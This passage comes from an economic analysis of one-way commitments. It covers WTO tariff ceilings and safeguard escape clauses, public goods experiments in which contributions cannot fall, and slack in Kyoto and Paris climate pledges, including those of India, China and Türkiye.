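At a cost of 0.25%, the government is allowed to escape whenever θ is above 0.24, and its tariff then jumps from 6.4% to at least 13.6%. If the government could decide for itself, it would pay for an investigation whenever θ was above about 0.16.

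When the cost reaches about 0.35%, the best ceiling jumps from about 7% to 60%, and above that cost nobody uses the escape clause. Beshkar and Bond prove that slack and escape never appear together when all levels of pressure are equally likely and the government's preferred tariff moves closer to the jointly best one as pressure rises. Under other assumptions, an agreement can contain both.

Real governments use escape clauses far less often than this example implies. In Beshkar and Bond's data on 106 WTO members, governments had opened a safeguard case on 0.39% of product lines and adopted a measure on 0.16%, while 54% of lines had slack. Either political pressure rarely swings so widely, or verification costs much more than a fraction of a percent of imports.

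### Do governments with less slack escape more often?

Beshkar and Bond used data on tariffs and safeguards from 1996 to 2009 to test the prediction about market power. Going from the 5th to the 95th percentile of market power lowered the probability that a product had slack by 14 or 30 percentage points, depending on the measure of market power. The same change raised the chance of a safeguard from 0.2% to 0.7% on one measure and from 0.05% to 1% on the other. Both results fit the model, but large importers may also use safeguards more because they have better-staffed trade agencies.

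There is less evidence for the claim that matters most for under-pledging, that cheaper verification leads to tighter ceilings. Beshkar and Bond cite Kucik and Reinhardt, who found that countries with anti-dumping laws were more likely to join the WTO and had lower ceilings. An anti-dumping law gives a country procedures for investigations, which should make each one cheaper. But a government may pass such a law because it already plans to open its markets, and that plan could also explain its lower ceilings.

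Most other studies test whether governments that lack slack turn to temporary protection instead. Earlier work looked for a rise in anti-dumping cases after tariff cuts, with mixed results. Kuenzel, in *WTO Tariff Commitments and Temporary Protection*, argues that tariff cuts are the wrong measure, because a government that cuts its tariff from 20% to 10% under a 50% ceiling can reverse the cut and so has little need for an escape clause.

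Kuenzel followed products in 30 WTO members from 1996 to 2014 and estimated how the slack on a product in one year related to the chance of a new investigation the next. He controlled for anything that affected all of a country's products in a given year, such as a recession, and for lasting differences between industries. A fall in slack from 22 percentage points to zero was associated with a rise of 0.29 percentage points in the chance of an investigation, which is large relative to the average chance of 0.42%. Changes in the tariff did not predict investigations.

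The link held when Kuenzel left out India, Peru, the EU and the United States, the heaviest users of temporary protection. It was stronger for safeguards than for anti-dumping or countervailing duties, as one would expect if safeguards are the closest substitute for an ordinary tariff increase. It was about twice as strong as average in metals and absent in clothing, where many importers could rely on quotas for part of the period.

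Kuenzel cautions that the estimates may not be causal. A powerful steel lobby, for example, could push the tariff up to the ceiling, which removes the slack, and also win anti-dumping cases. Less slack would then coincide with more anti-dumping cases even if neither slack nor anti-dumping was a substitute for the other. Kuenzel partly addressed this by controlling for investigations of the same product in the previous three years, a rough measure of an industry's influence, and the estimate shrank only slightly.

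A government without slack can also turn to measures that its tariff commitments do not cover. Kuenzel (2024), in *Non-tariff Measures vs. Tariffs*, extended the analysis to 97 countries between 1996 and 2020 and almost two million new measures, including health rules for food, technical standards, quotas and price controls. Increasing slack from zero to 30 points was associated with a 1.04 percentage point drop in the chance of a new measure on a product, which averaged 10.2%. The link appeared in 10 of 14 categories of measure.

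This effect is proportionally much smaller than the one for temporary protection. It is also less certain, since the estimated drop ranges from about 0.2 to 1.2 points under other methods of adjusting for differences between countries and products. One of the stronger links was with rules on exports, which do little to protect domestic producers from imports, so some of the correlation may come from countries that regulate particular products heavily in general. Even so, the correlation suggests that a tight ceiling may push some protection into less visible forms, such as food-safety rules, which require no finding of injury.

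### Governments that have both

Many emerging economies have both slack and laws that allow temporary protective duties, usually called trade remedies, so they can choose between them case by case. Pelc and Busch (2013), in *Law, politics, and the true cost of protectionism*, studied 22 such economies. They argue that governments use trade remedies when an import surge is large enough for them to prove injury but small enough that they still have a reason to prove it, and use slack otherwise. They report that their tests strongly support this.

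After a small surge, an investigation would probably fail, so slack is the only lawful way to raise the tariff. The result for very large surges is more surprising, because in the cap-and-escape model the government escapes whenever pressure is high enough. Pelc and Busch stress that a government using a remedy signals to trading partners that its departure from free trade is temporary, because it has submitted to strict methods and legal review. Perhaps that signal matters less when everyone can see the emergency. Whatever the reason, the finding suggests that an escape clause replaces only some of the slack a government would want.

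### What this implies for one-way rules

Similar reasoning applies to other commitments that a party can tighten but not loosen. Halac and Yared's *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* analyses a general case in which an overseer sets limits for someone who is better informed but always inclined to go too far. If verification costs little enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. If it costs more, the overseer may do better to require verification only for intermediate actions.

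The inspection agency from the first section shows why checking matters. It expected to make 80 inspections but pledged only 70, because each missing inspection carried a penalty of 4. Suppose half of its bad years, regardless of severity, have causes it can prove, such as floods, and a proven excuse cancels the penalty. The average penalty for a missing inspection then falls to 2, and the agency pledges 80. The escape clause removes all the slack, but the pledge still means something because the agency faces the full penalty for shortfalls it cannot excuse.

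If nobody can check the excuses, the agency will claim a flood every year. It then expects no penalty and will pledge 100 inspections or more, whatever it thinks it can manage. This also removes the slack, but it makes the pledge worthless. An observer looking only at the size of the pledge would think the second clause had worked better than the first.

Even when proof is possible, it can be too expensive. A small economy may be unable to justify a long investigation over a product it hardly imports, so a loose ceiling makes more sense. The analogy with unilateral pledges is imperfect because the two countries in Beshkar and Bond's model choose the ceiling together, and so lower it whenever that benefits them jointly. A party that sets its own pledge might welcome an escape clause and still keep its slack.

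### When escape is too easy

Critics object that trade remedies make tariff ceilings meaningless. *Antidumping in Asia's Emerging Giants* (Wu, 2012) describes anti-dumping as "A Lax Legal Standard Sanctioning Protectionism" in a section on its appeal. The importing government investigates its own industry's complaint, and 73% of the investigations in Kuenzel's 30-country sample ended in a new duty. This suggests that an industry that gets an investigation will probably get protection, but it doesn't prove that the standard is lax, since firms with weak cases may not apply.

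How often governments use escape clauses gives a rough idea of how much of their commitments remains in force. Kuenzel cites International Monetary Fund figures showing that temporary protection covered 0.5% of products worldwide in 1990 and 2.5% in 2015. Even after this fivefold increase, 97.5% of products were outside these measures. Removing escape clauses might not produce stricter commitments. The WTO's *Trade policy commitments and contingency measure* (2009) warns that rules with too little flexibility may become politically unsustainable.

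The stronger form of the objection is about who checks the government's findings. In Beshkar and Bond's model, an investigation reveals the truth to everybody. In practice it produces a claim by the importing government, which other countries could contest at the WTO. According to Bown's *Trump Ended WTO Dispute Settlement. Trade Remedies are Needed to Fix it* (2022), the resulting rulings fell disproportionately on American trade remedies, and the United States responded by ending the dispute system in 2019. A government that exaggerates a finding of injury now has less to fear from a legal challenge, so exporters can rely on the ceilings less than when their governments negotiated them, even though the ceilings have not changed.

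## Laboratory games in which contributions cannot fall

In a laboratory, researchers can change how hard a commitment is to weaken and keep everything else the same. Some groups play a game in which nobody may reduce a contribution, others play it without that restriction, and the researchers compare the results. They can't make this comparison with trade data, which don't show what governments would have promised if tariff ceilings had been easier or harder to raise.

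### The public goods game

These experiments use the public goods game, in which each player decides how much of a sum of money to keep and how much to put into a common fund. The fund pays out more than the players put in, and everyone gets an equal share whether or not they contributed. Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024), in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, had groups of four play five rounds together. Each player received 100 tokens a round, and each token in the fund paid half a token to every player. A player's earnings in a round were therefore

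100 − g + 0.5·G

where g is the player's own contribution and G is the group's total. A contributed token earns the group two tokens, but only half a token goes back to the person who gave it. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 200 tokens, compared with 100 if nobody contributes. If one player contributes 100 and the others nothing, the contributor ends up with 50 and the others with 150. A purely selfish player would give nothing.

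In practice, where contributions can fall, most groups start fairly generously and then contribute less. Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as others do and cut back when others don't. A one-way rule prevents them from cutting back. Suppose a player contributes 40 tokens in the first round and the other three contribute nothing, which costs the player 20 tokens. Without the rule, the player can then stop contributing, but under the rule the player has to contribute at least 40 in every remaining round and could lose 100 tokens over the whole game. To limit the possible loss to 20, the player would have to start at 8.

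### What happened under the one-way rule

The experiment's 368 participants were students whom the University of Cologne's laboratory recruited and supervised online. In about half of the 92 groups, no player could contribute less in one round than in the round before. This rule was motivated by the Paris climate agreement, under which countries are expected to make each new pledge go further than the last. The experiment also varied whether players made a single decision each round or built up their contributions in five steps, which let them react to each other along the way.

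| Average contribution (tokens) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decision a round, no rule | 46.4 | 40.5 | 33.4 | 26.2 | 11.1 | 31.5 |
| One decision a round, one-way rule | 20.9 | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.1 | 35.6 | 28.7 |
| Five decisions a round, no rule | 67.8 | 62.1 | 59.2 | 56.4 | 52.1 | 59.5 |
| Five decisions a round, one-way rule | 47.1 | 55.9 | 59.0 | 61.9 | 68.1 | 58.4 |

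With one decision a round, players under the one-way rule contributed less than half as much as the others at the start and more than three times as much at the end. These differences roughly cancelled out, and the difference between the overall averages was not statistically significant. The pattern was similar with five decisions a round, though contributions were much higher throughout.

The rule may have affected the total even though the difference was not significant. Gallier and colleagues chose a sample that could detect the large effect of frequent decisions, but recognised that it would probably be too small to detect an effect of the rule. For groups making one decision a round, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 12 tokens a round to a gain of about 6.

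The comparison also depends on how long the game lasts. Groups under the one-way rule had overtaken the others by the fourth round, so the rule might have come out ahead in a longer game. But players who knew that their first contribution would bind them for ten rounds might have started even lower. Part of the rule's advantage in the last round probably came from players in the other groups cutting their contributions because the game was about to end.

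### Fear of exploitation

The researchers argue that players started low because they could not withdraw if others took advantage of them. They first explored this idea in a simulation where half of the players never contributed and the other half, the cooperators, reacted to the rest of their group. A cooperator who had given more than the others' average dropped to that average, and one who had given less moved halfway up to it.

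In the simulation, when cooperators started at the same level with and without the one-way rule, the rule raised average contributions from 11.2 to 27.1 tokens because it stopped them from cutting back. The benefit disappeared when they started about 59% lower under the rule. This fits the results from real participants well, who started 55% lower under the rule and showed no clear gain from it. But the simulation did not predict how far the starting level would fall, and simulated players contributed much less overall than real ones.

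Real players reacted more strongly to being exploited than to exploiting others. When they made one decision per round and were free to lower their contributions, those who had given more than the rest of their group cut their next contribution by an average of 17.2 tokens, while those who had given less raised theirs by only 6.2. A player who expects to want a large cut has good reason to be wary of a rule that forbids it.

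*The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas* (Gallier and Sturm, 2020) reports an earlier experiment with 340 participants in Magdeburg. Groups played the five-period game five times, and the restriction was lifted at the start of each new game, so players who had given more than the rest of their group in one game could cut back in the next. Under the two one-way rules, these players lowered their cooperation by about 7 and 9 percentage points. Without a rule, their cooperation changed by less than one point.

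This fits a fear of being exploited again, but it could also be delayed retaliation. Players without the rule could respond to free riders during the game, whereas those under it had to wait for the next one. The low contributions at the start of the first game are better evidence of fear, since nobody had been exploited yet. Neither experiment directly shows why players chose those contributions.

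### When caution makes the group worse off

In the Magdeburg experiment, the one-way rules clearly reduced total contributions. One rule barred players from lowering their contribution from one period to the next, and the other required them to raise it. Under the payoffs, which differed from those in Cologne, a selfish player would contribute 15 of the 100 tokens, while the group would do best if everyone gave 90. Gallier and Sturm measured cooperation on a scale from 0% at 15 tokens to 100% at 90.

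| Cooperation rate (%) | First period | Last period | All periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 49.4 | 28.7 | 39.8 |
| Contributions cannot fall | 11.3 | 32.3 | 22.3 |
| Contributions must rise | 10.1 | 30.3 | 20.3 |

Groups without a rule contributed an average of 897 tokens per game. Groups whose contributions could not fall gave 635, or 29% less, and groups whose contributions had to rise gave 604. Rational, selfish players would have contributed 15 tokens in every period with or without a rule against reductions.

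Experience made players more cautious. Where contributions could not fall, first-period cooperation dropped from 21.7% in the first game to 7.6% in the fifth. In groups without a rule, it dropped only from 57.4% to 45.7%.

The results from Cologne and Magdeburg conflict less than they appear to, because the 29% loss in Magdeburg is within the range that the Cologne data allow for groups making one decision a round. Together, the experiments give strong evidence that people contribute less at the start under a one-way rule, but no evidence that the rule raises total contributions over five rounds. It is less clear whether the rule lowers the total.

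Gallier and Sturm also worked on the Cologne experiment, so the research teams behind these findings overlap. Participants earned an average of €13.10 in Cologne and €9.50 in Magdeburg. Students who make a mistake in these games bear the whole cost themselves, but they lose little. An organisation may have far more at stake, and also more time and expertise to work out what it can safely promise.

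### Small steps make a one-way rule less frightening

Frequent decisions raised contributions more than anything else in the Cologne experiment, nearly doubling them with or without the one-way rule. They also reduced the caution that the rule caused. Players under the rule initially contributed 55% less than players without it when they made one decision a round, but only 31% less when they made five.

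The economist Thomas Schelling suggested in 1960 that parties who don't trust each other can build cooperation through a series of small commitments, each of which risks little and tests whether the others will reciprocate. Players in Cologne behaved this way. In groups with five decisions a round and no one-way rule, they contributed an average of 17.7 tokens at the first decision, compared with the 46.4 that players with a single decision gave in the first round. They kept adding tokens, including 7.7 at the fifth decision.

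Small steps also made it harder for players to exploit each other. The researchers compared each player's contribution at a decision with the average of the other three. In groups without the one-way rule, the middle half of these differences spanned 35 tokens with one decision a round and about 6 with five. Some of this narrowing is automatic, because players gave less at each decision (about 12 tokens on average instead of 31.5), but the differences shrank considerably more than the contributions did.

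Players who made five decisions a round could not take tokens back within the round, even in groups without the one-way rule. This restriction made people cautious when it lasted for the whole game, but they still cooperated when it lasted for one round and applied to small amounts.

Older experiments that Gallier and Sturm describe found that such short-term restrictions can even help. Dorsey in 1992, and Kurzban and colleagues in 2001, let players continually update their contributions, with only the final figure in each round counting. Players contributed more when they could only raise their figure than when they could also lower it. A generous offer means little if its maker can withdraw it just before the round ends, but others can safely respond to one that can't be lowered. Neither experiment carried the restriction into the next round, so a player who had been too generous could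 start again from zero.

A one-way rule therefore seems most likely to produce low opening commitments when each step is large and the parties see little of what others do before they commit. Each party risks less when the rule locks in many small steps.

### Minimums that apply to everyone

A one-way rule holds generous players to their high contributions without requiring anything of free riders. In *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect*, Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022) tried to correct this by setting a minimum contribution for the whole group. Every player proposed a minimum before each game, and the lowest proposal was used. It was binding in the first period for some groups and only a recommendation for others. After the first period, contributions could not fall in either case.

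When the minimum is binding, a high proposal carries little risk. If one player proposes 90 tokens and another proposes 30, everyone has to give at least 30, and nobody has to give 90. Proposing less than 90 can only lower the minimum for everyone, so even a selfish player has no reason to do it.

Groups with a binding minimum cooperated at an average rate of 49.3%, compared with 24.5% for groups that had only the one-way rule. Cooperation in these groups rose from 41.9% in the first game to 54.8% in the fifth, as players learned to propose higher minimums. It did not exceed 65% in any game, so many groups continued to set the minimum well below the best level.

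Recommended minimums worked just as well at first, with cooperation of 48.6% in the first game. But some players gave less than the agreed minimum, and others responded by giving less too. By the fifth game, the average opening contribution was 8.9 percentage points below the minimum the groups had just agreed. Over the whole experiment, cooperation was about ten percentage points higher than under the one-way rule alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

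The experiment is weaker as a repeat test of the one-way rule because Alt and colleagues took most of the groups without minimums from the Magdeburg data. They recruited 236 new participants, but their new sessions included only 19 such groups. Contributions in these groups were also lower under the one-way rule, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Players in Alt and colleagues' experiment could not reduce their own contributions in any version with a minimum, but they contributed more when the rules also prevented everyone else from falling below the agreed level. This fits the earlier point that binding commitments can reassure each party about the others.

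### Minimums that lower generous contributions

Setting a minimum can also lead people who were giving more than that to give less. In *The hidden costs of imposing minimum contributions to a global public good* (Abraham, Glejtková and Krčál, 2025), 309 participants in Brno decided how much of 1,000 Czech crowns (about €40) to spend on cancelling carbon emission permits. They chose first without a minimum, then once with a minimum of 100 crowns and once with a minimum of 300. Each participant had a one in ten chance that one of their choices would be carried out with real money.

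A minimum of 100 crowns reduced average giving from 344 crowns to 320, while a minimum of 300 increased it to 411. Under both, people who had given more than the minimum gave less. Among participants for whom chance determined the minimum, those who had given more than 100 crowns cut their average contribution from 439 to 398 under the lower minimum, and those who had given more than 300 cut theirs from 552 to 521 under the higher one. The higher minimum still raised the total because it forced many more people to increase their contributions.

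Letting groups vote on the minimum made no clear difference. Expectations may have mattered more. Generous participants predicted that the other members of their group would give 20% less under the lower minimum, but average giving fell by only about 4%. They may have given less because they expected others to, although they may instead have decided to give less first and then assumed that others felt the same.

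The design probably exaggerates the reaction of generous people, because those who gave unusually large amounts the first time would tend to give somewhat less the second time, with or without a minimum. This tendency cannot explain why giving fell across the whole sample under the lower minimum, but people may also have become less generous with repetition. A group that chose twice without a minimum would have helped to separate these effects, but the experiment did not include one. Abraham and colleagues point to an earlier study that randomised the order and found that the order made no difference.

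In Alt and colleagues' game, the minimum protected participants from losing money to free riders. It could not do so in Brno, where participants received no financial return from other people's contributions, and this may be why the results differ. In both cases, people gave less when they expected less from others, and a low common standard may encourage that expectation.

### High starting levels that people could undo

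The experiments so far tested formal restrictions, but people may also be reluctant to reduce a commitment even when the rules allow it. In *Ratchet up or down?*, Gallier, Kesternich and colleagues studied this with 139 members of United Nations youth associations from 51 countries. Participants from richer countries had 30 tokens each and those from poorer countries had 10. In one version of the game, the common fund started empty. In the other, the experimenters had already placed 40% of each person's tokens in it, and participants could add more or take their own share back out.

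Taking everything out was the most profitable choice, but nobody did it, and only 10% of participants took out any tokens. Participants added an average of 4.6 tokens when they started with tokens in the fund, compared with 7.0 when they didn't. But because they left most of the original tokens there, the fund ended up with 13.8 tokens per person, about twice as many as in the other version.

This suggests that people can feel bound by an existing level even when no rule or penalty prevents them from lowering it. It doesn't show that they would have chosen a high starting level themselves, because the experimenters set it and participants made only one decision, so they didn't have to consider how a choice would bind them later. Reluctance to go back on a commitment could even make people more hesitant to make one, but this experiment could not have detected that.

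### When promises are separate from contributions

In the one-way games, each contribution was also a promise, because it set the minimum the player could give in the next round. A player who wanted to keep future obligations low had to contribute less now, which is closer to withholding contributions than to promising less than one intends to give. If players could have promised 20 tokens while giving 45, their caution might have hurt the group much less.

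Separating the two changes the result. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) had 195 students in groups of five set a collective target, pledge individual amounts and then decide what to contribute. Each group had 100 chips, 25 cheap and 75 expensive. If it contributed 50 or fewer, every member was certain to lose €20. Each chip above 50 reduced the chance of that loss, which fell to zero at 100.

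On average, groups over-pledged: they pledged less than their target and contributed less than they had pledged. People who pledged little nearly always gave little, but those who pledged a lot did not always give a lot. The six least successful groups pledged an average of 74.5 chips per group, and each contributed 50 or fewer.

The agency model in the first section predicts this when a promise brings a benefit and breaking it carries little penalty. Here, players who saw higher pledges from the rest of their group expected higher contributions, and those who expected more also gave more. A generous pledge could therefore encourage others to contribute, and the rules imposed no financial penalty for breaking it.

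Barrett and Dannenberg also tested the effect of scrutiny by having players in some groups grade one another on a six-point scale. When grading took place after all contributions, players who had pledged more received worse grades than others who had given the same amount. Pledges were still higher in these groups than in groups without a review, the opposite of what we would expect if even mild criticism led people to promise less. This was apparently because groups that expected a review set higher targets. Contributions were also 19% higher, but that difference could be due to chance. A bad grade from a stranger is a very small penalty for giving less than pledged, so the result is weak evidence of how people would react to a serious one.

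*Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, by Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), introduced a financial penalty. Groups of three chose how much to produce, knowing that higher total production made a costly disaster more likely for each of them. In some groups, members could pledge to stay below a production limit they chose, vote on the set of pledges, and then decide individually whether to join the agreement. Under some of these agreements, members paid a fine for every unit they produced above their limit, and everyone who had joined shared the proceeds.

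Most participants joined and kept their pledges, but the pledges were too weak to reduce production, with or without fines. These pledges resemble treaties that states keep because the treaties require little. If players had been making cautious pledges and then cutting production further, total production should have fallen. Del Ponte and colleagues also let players choose new limits every three rounds, so a pledge that proved too strict would not bind them for long.

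None of these experiments included a separate pledge that could only become stricter. They also left out much of the inspection agency's uncertainty about its own capacity. Players in the one-way games knew exactly what they could afford and were unsure only about one another. Their low opening contributions are good evidence that people become cautious when they cannot withdraw from a bad bargain. But a direct test of under-pledging would need players who are unsure of their own future costs and can do more than they have promised.

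## Climate pledges that are padded, conditional or easily met

Governments that set climate targets do not know how fast their economies will grow over the next decade or what clean power will cost, an uncertainty that was absent from the laboratory games. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and submits a new one every five years.

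### What the Paris Agreement requires

Article 4.3 of the agreement states that each new NDC "will represent a progression beyond" the current one and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". Article 4.11 lets a country adjust its pledge between rounds "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". Together they form a soft rule that pledges should only get stronger. The treaty uses "shall" for its firmest duties, but Article 4.3 uses "will". Article 4.11 does not expressly forbid countries from weakening their pledges, and in 2017 American lawyers disagreed about whether the United States could stay in the agreement with a weaker target.

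The Paris Agreement requires each country to submit a pledge and pursue policies aimed at meeting it, but does not require the country to succeed. The committee that oversees compliance cannot impose penalties. In 2025 the International Court of Justice held, in a non-binding advisory opinion, that governments' discretion over their targets is limited.

The rule also leaves open how large a progression has to be. New Zealand pledged to cut emissions to 50% below their 2005 level by 2030, and then to 51–55% below it by 2035. In 2020, Brazil weakened its pledge without changing the percentage. It had promised a 43% cut from 2005 by 2030, and it repeated that figure after raising its estimate of 2005 emissions from 2.1 to 2.8 billion tonnes. The higher estimate raised the emissions allowed in 2030 from 1.2 to 1.6 billion tonnes. A new government restored the original level in 2023.

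The main penalty for weakening a climate pledge is therefore embarrassment, plus whatever voters and courts at home impose. The inspection agency in the first section would promise too much if its penalty were that small. Slack in climate pledges therefore needs another explanation, unless governments fear embarrassment more than the treaty's wording suggests.

### Surplus allowances under Kyoto

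The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was stricter than Paris. It gave each industrialised country that joined a fixed number of emission allowances for 2008 to 2012. Each allowance covered one tonne of carbon dioxide, and countries could sell those they didn't need. Russia and Ukraine agreed to keep their average emissions over that period at or below the 1990 level. But Soviet heavy industry had collapsed since 1990, and by 1997 Russia's emissions were already over a third below their 1990 level and Ukraine's were about half of theirs.

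Russia had allowances for about 16.6 billion tonnes over the five years and emitted about 11 billion, so roughly a third of its allowances were surplus. Ukraine had about 4.6 billion and emitted about 2 billion, leaving a surplus of more than half.

Later improvement cannot explain this slack, which existed from the first day, but caution might. If Russian industry had recovered to its Soviet size with its Soviet equipment, the country would have needed most of its allowances, and no one in 1997 could rule that out. Russia could also sell spare allowances, though, and a stricter target would have left it with fewer. Even a government certain that its emissions would stay low would have asked for the same generous baseline, so the surplus is weak evidence of hedging.

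Other governments knew about the surplus, which critics called "hot air", and accepted it. Some expected to buy the allowances to meet their own targets cheaply. After the United States refused to ratify the protocol, the agreement could not take effect without Russia, so the others had little leverage to ask Russia for more.

The parties later removed some of the slack. In Doha in 2012, they adopted a rule for the protocol's second period, from 2013 to 2020, that cancelled allowances above a country's recent emissions. Russia, Ukraine and Belarus objected. Russia took no target for that period, but it had announced this well before the meeting, so its absence isn't evidence that the tighter rule drove it away.

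### Targets that existing policies already meet

Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares national pledges with the emissions it expects under existing policies. According to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), UNEP's 2026 report found that only six G20 members will probably meet their unconditional 2030 targets with those policies: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye.

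A country on course to meet a target may have little room to spare. Russia and Türkiye do seem to have slack, because the pledges they submitted in 2025 appeared less ambitious than their existing energy policies, according to an earlier UNEP assessment reported in The Nation (Thailand)'s *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025).

The slack in Türkiye's pledge comes from its baseline. In 2023 it promised to cut its 2030 emissions to 41% below a projected 1,175 million tonnes. That makes the target about 695 million tonnes, a third more than the 524 million Türkiye emitted in 2020, so it can meet the target while its emissions rise. In 2025 they rose by more than those of any other major emitter except the United States, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

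#### How much room India has

India has pledged to cut its emissions intensity, the amount it emits per unit of economic output, to 45% below the 2005 level by 2030. Its new target for 2035 is 47% below. Rai (2026) reports in *India likely to meet climate targets as UNEP warns of global emissions* that UNEP considers both targets within reach.

The step from 45% to 47% satisfies the progression rule, but it requires intensity to fall by only about 0.7% a year between 2030 and 2035. India told the UN that its intensity fell 36% between 2005 and 2020, or about 2.9% a year. The table compares the pledges with a projection that continues that pace and takes no account of new policies.

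| Year | Pledged intensity (2005 = 100) | Intensity on past trend | Extra emissions the pledge allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 55 | 47.5 | 16% |
| 2035 | 53 | 41.0 | 29% |

On this trend, India would have reached its 2030 target in about 2025. UNEP estimates that India emitted 4.5 billion tonnes that year. If its economy grew 6% a year, its emissions in 2035 would be 6 billion tonnes on the trend and could be about 7.7 billion under the pledge, which leaves about 1.7 billion tonnes of slack.

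The pandemic distorted the figures for 2020, but the result is similar if the trend is based on the 33% reduction that India reported up to 2019. The pledge would then allow 25% more emissions in 2035 than the trend implies, instead of 29%. A bigger doubt is that the trend may not last, because India still has to build much of its housing, roads and industry, and steel and cement are hard to make without emissions. If intensity fell at half its past rate after 2025, it would reach about 48 in 2035, still below the level pledged.

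An intensity target already protects India against one of its largest risks, because permitted emissions rise automatically when the economy grows faster than expected. A government worried mainly about growth would need little extra slack.

#### Slack and shortfall across the G20

When analysts add up all the pledges, over-achievement in some countries hides failure in others. *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (Kizhakedath, 2025) gives UNEP figures showing that G20 members were together on course to emit 2 billion tonnes more than their 2030 targets allowed. Adjusting for countries expected to do better than they had promised raised the shortfall to as much as 4 billion tonnes, which implies that those countries had up to about 2 billion tonnes of slack in their pledges.

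These figures still included the United States, which accounted for a large part of the shortfall. Even so, they show why a collective total is weak evidence of how cautious each country's pledge was. If half the members of a group promise too much and half too little, the errors can cancel out and make the group's promises look accurate.

Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) uses a country's expected emissions in place of its target wherever the target would allow more. It estimates that the world will warm by 2.7°C by 2100 under current policies and by 2.6°C if governments also meet their 2030 and 2035 targets. The small difference suggests that most near-term pledges require little beyond what governments are already doing, much as the early acid rain treaty did.

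Countries with slack in their 2030 targets could tighten them, as Article 4.11 of the Paris Agreement allows. The Mail & Guardian reports that Mexico was the only G20 member to do so in its latest plan. India, China and Türkiye left their targets unchanged, though all three are expected to meet them. They may want to keep the slack in case they need it, and they also had little to gain from tightening, since no other country offered anything in return.

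### Pledges with conditions attached

Many developing countries make one unconditional promise and another that goes further but depends on money, technology or other help from abroad. About four in five of the pledges filed in the first round after Paris had at least one condition.

Many countries make part of their pledge conditional, but these parts add little to the total cut in emissions. The UN climate secretariat estimated in October 2026 that the latest pledges would bring global emissions to 6% below their 2019 level by 2035, or 9% below if countries also carried out the conditional parts, according to Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026). The difference is roughly 1.7 billion tonnes. The Dutch environmental agency PBL found a similar difference in *The new NDCs for 2035*, with cuts of 8–9% from the unconditional pledges and 11–12%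 from all of them.

UNEP's 2026 report estimates that fully implementing the pledges would cut emissions to 11–15% below 2025 levels by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). If the low end of that range excludes the pledges' conditional parts and the high end includes them, those parts account for up to four percentage points, or about 2.3 billion tonnes. In its previous report, UNEP estimated their effect on 2030 emissions at about 2 billion tonnes, according to an earlier Mail & Guardian article.

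Large emitters mostly make unconditional pledges. The *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025), from the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC), put emissions under the pledges it covered at 13.0 billion tonnes in 2035, or 12.3 billion if all conditions were met. A few weeks later, after China, the EU and many others had submitted their pledges, the UNFCCC's *Message to parties and observers NDC synthesis report update* (2025) put the total at 32.1 billion. It would be 31.4 billion with all conditions met, according to Mongabay-India's *As global emissions start to drop UN warns acceleration on climate action* (2025). The pledges now covered well over twice the emissions, but the conditional part was still 0.7 billion tonnes.

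#### Whether a condition is slack

Leaving a project out of an unconditional pledge creates slack only if the country expects to go ahead with it even without help. If the country cannot afford the project alone, leaving it out is accurate. Cheap solar power makes this slack more common, because a solar farm that needed foreign aid in 2015 may now attract private investors.

Countries also use conditions on finance to request payment, and slack of that kind should disappear once donors offer enough. This can rarely be tested with climate pledges, because many don't say how much money would be enough, and no institution decides whether donors have met the conditions. Climate finance averaged $1.9 trillion a year in 2023 and 2024, 32% more than in the previous two years, according to Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). Private investment,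 including households buying electric cars, drove most of the increase, so a developing country could reasonably say that this wasn't the help it had asked for.

A condition that nobody checks also lets a government announce an ambitious number and later blame the donors if it misses.

Some pledges are conditional on what other countries do. For 2020, the EU pledged to cut emissions 20% from 1990 levels, and offered 30% if other developed countries made comparable commitments. It never judged that they had, so it kept the 20% target. Its emissions were about 24% below 1990 levels in 2019, and 31% below in 2020, when the pandemic closed factories and grounded aircraft. The EU therefore beat its unconditional pledge before the pandemic, but needed a recession to reach the conditional one. It seems to have held back the larger cut more as a bargaining tactic than from fear of failure, since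 it said openly what it wanted in exchange.

### China's 2035 target

On 24 September 2025, Xi Jinping told a UN summit by video that China would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035. This was China's first promise of an absolute reduction across its whole economy. Xi also promised to raise wind and solar capacity to more than six times the 2020 level, aiming for 3,600 gigawatts.

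The Nation reports that analysts called the emissions target easy to achieve. How easy it is depends on when emissions peak and at what level, and China specified neither. UNEP's estimates of 11.4 tonnes per person imply national emissions of about 16 billion tonnes in 2025. If that was the peak, China has promised to cut emissions by 1.1–1.6 billion tonnes in ten years, or 0.7–1% a year. If emissions instead rise another 3% before they peak, a 7% cut from the peak would leave them about 4% below the 2025 level.

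UNEP's 2025 report projected that China's emissions would peak around 2025, according to Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, and the Mail & Guardian. Preliminary figures reported by NDTV a year later showed that emissions rose again in 2025. China can still raise its baseline by emitting more, which gives it some protection but also a perverse incentive to let emissions grow first. But a late peak would leave less time for the cut. If emissions peaked in 2028, China would have to reduce them by 1–1.5% a year, though from a higher level.

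The renewable energy target has clearer slack. China had about 1,400 gigawatts of wind and solar at the end of 2024, so reaching the target of 3,600 by the end of 2035 requires adding about 200 gigawatts a year. China installed about 360 in 2024, so it could slow construction by more than 40% and still meet the target. But officials had reason to expect a slowdown, because in June 2025 the government stopped guaranteeing fixed prices for electricity from new wind and solar farms.

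#### Does China promise little and deliver more?

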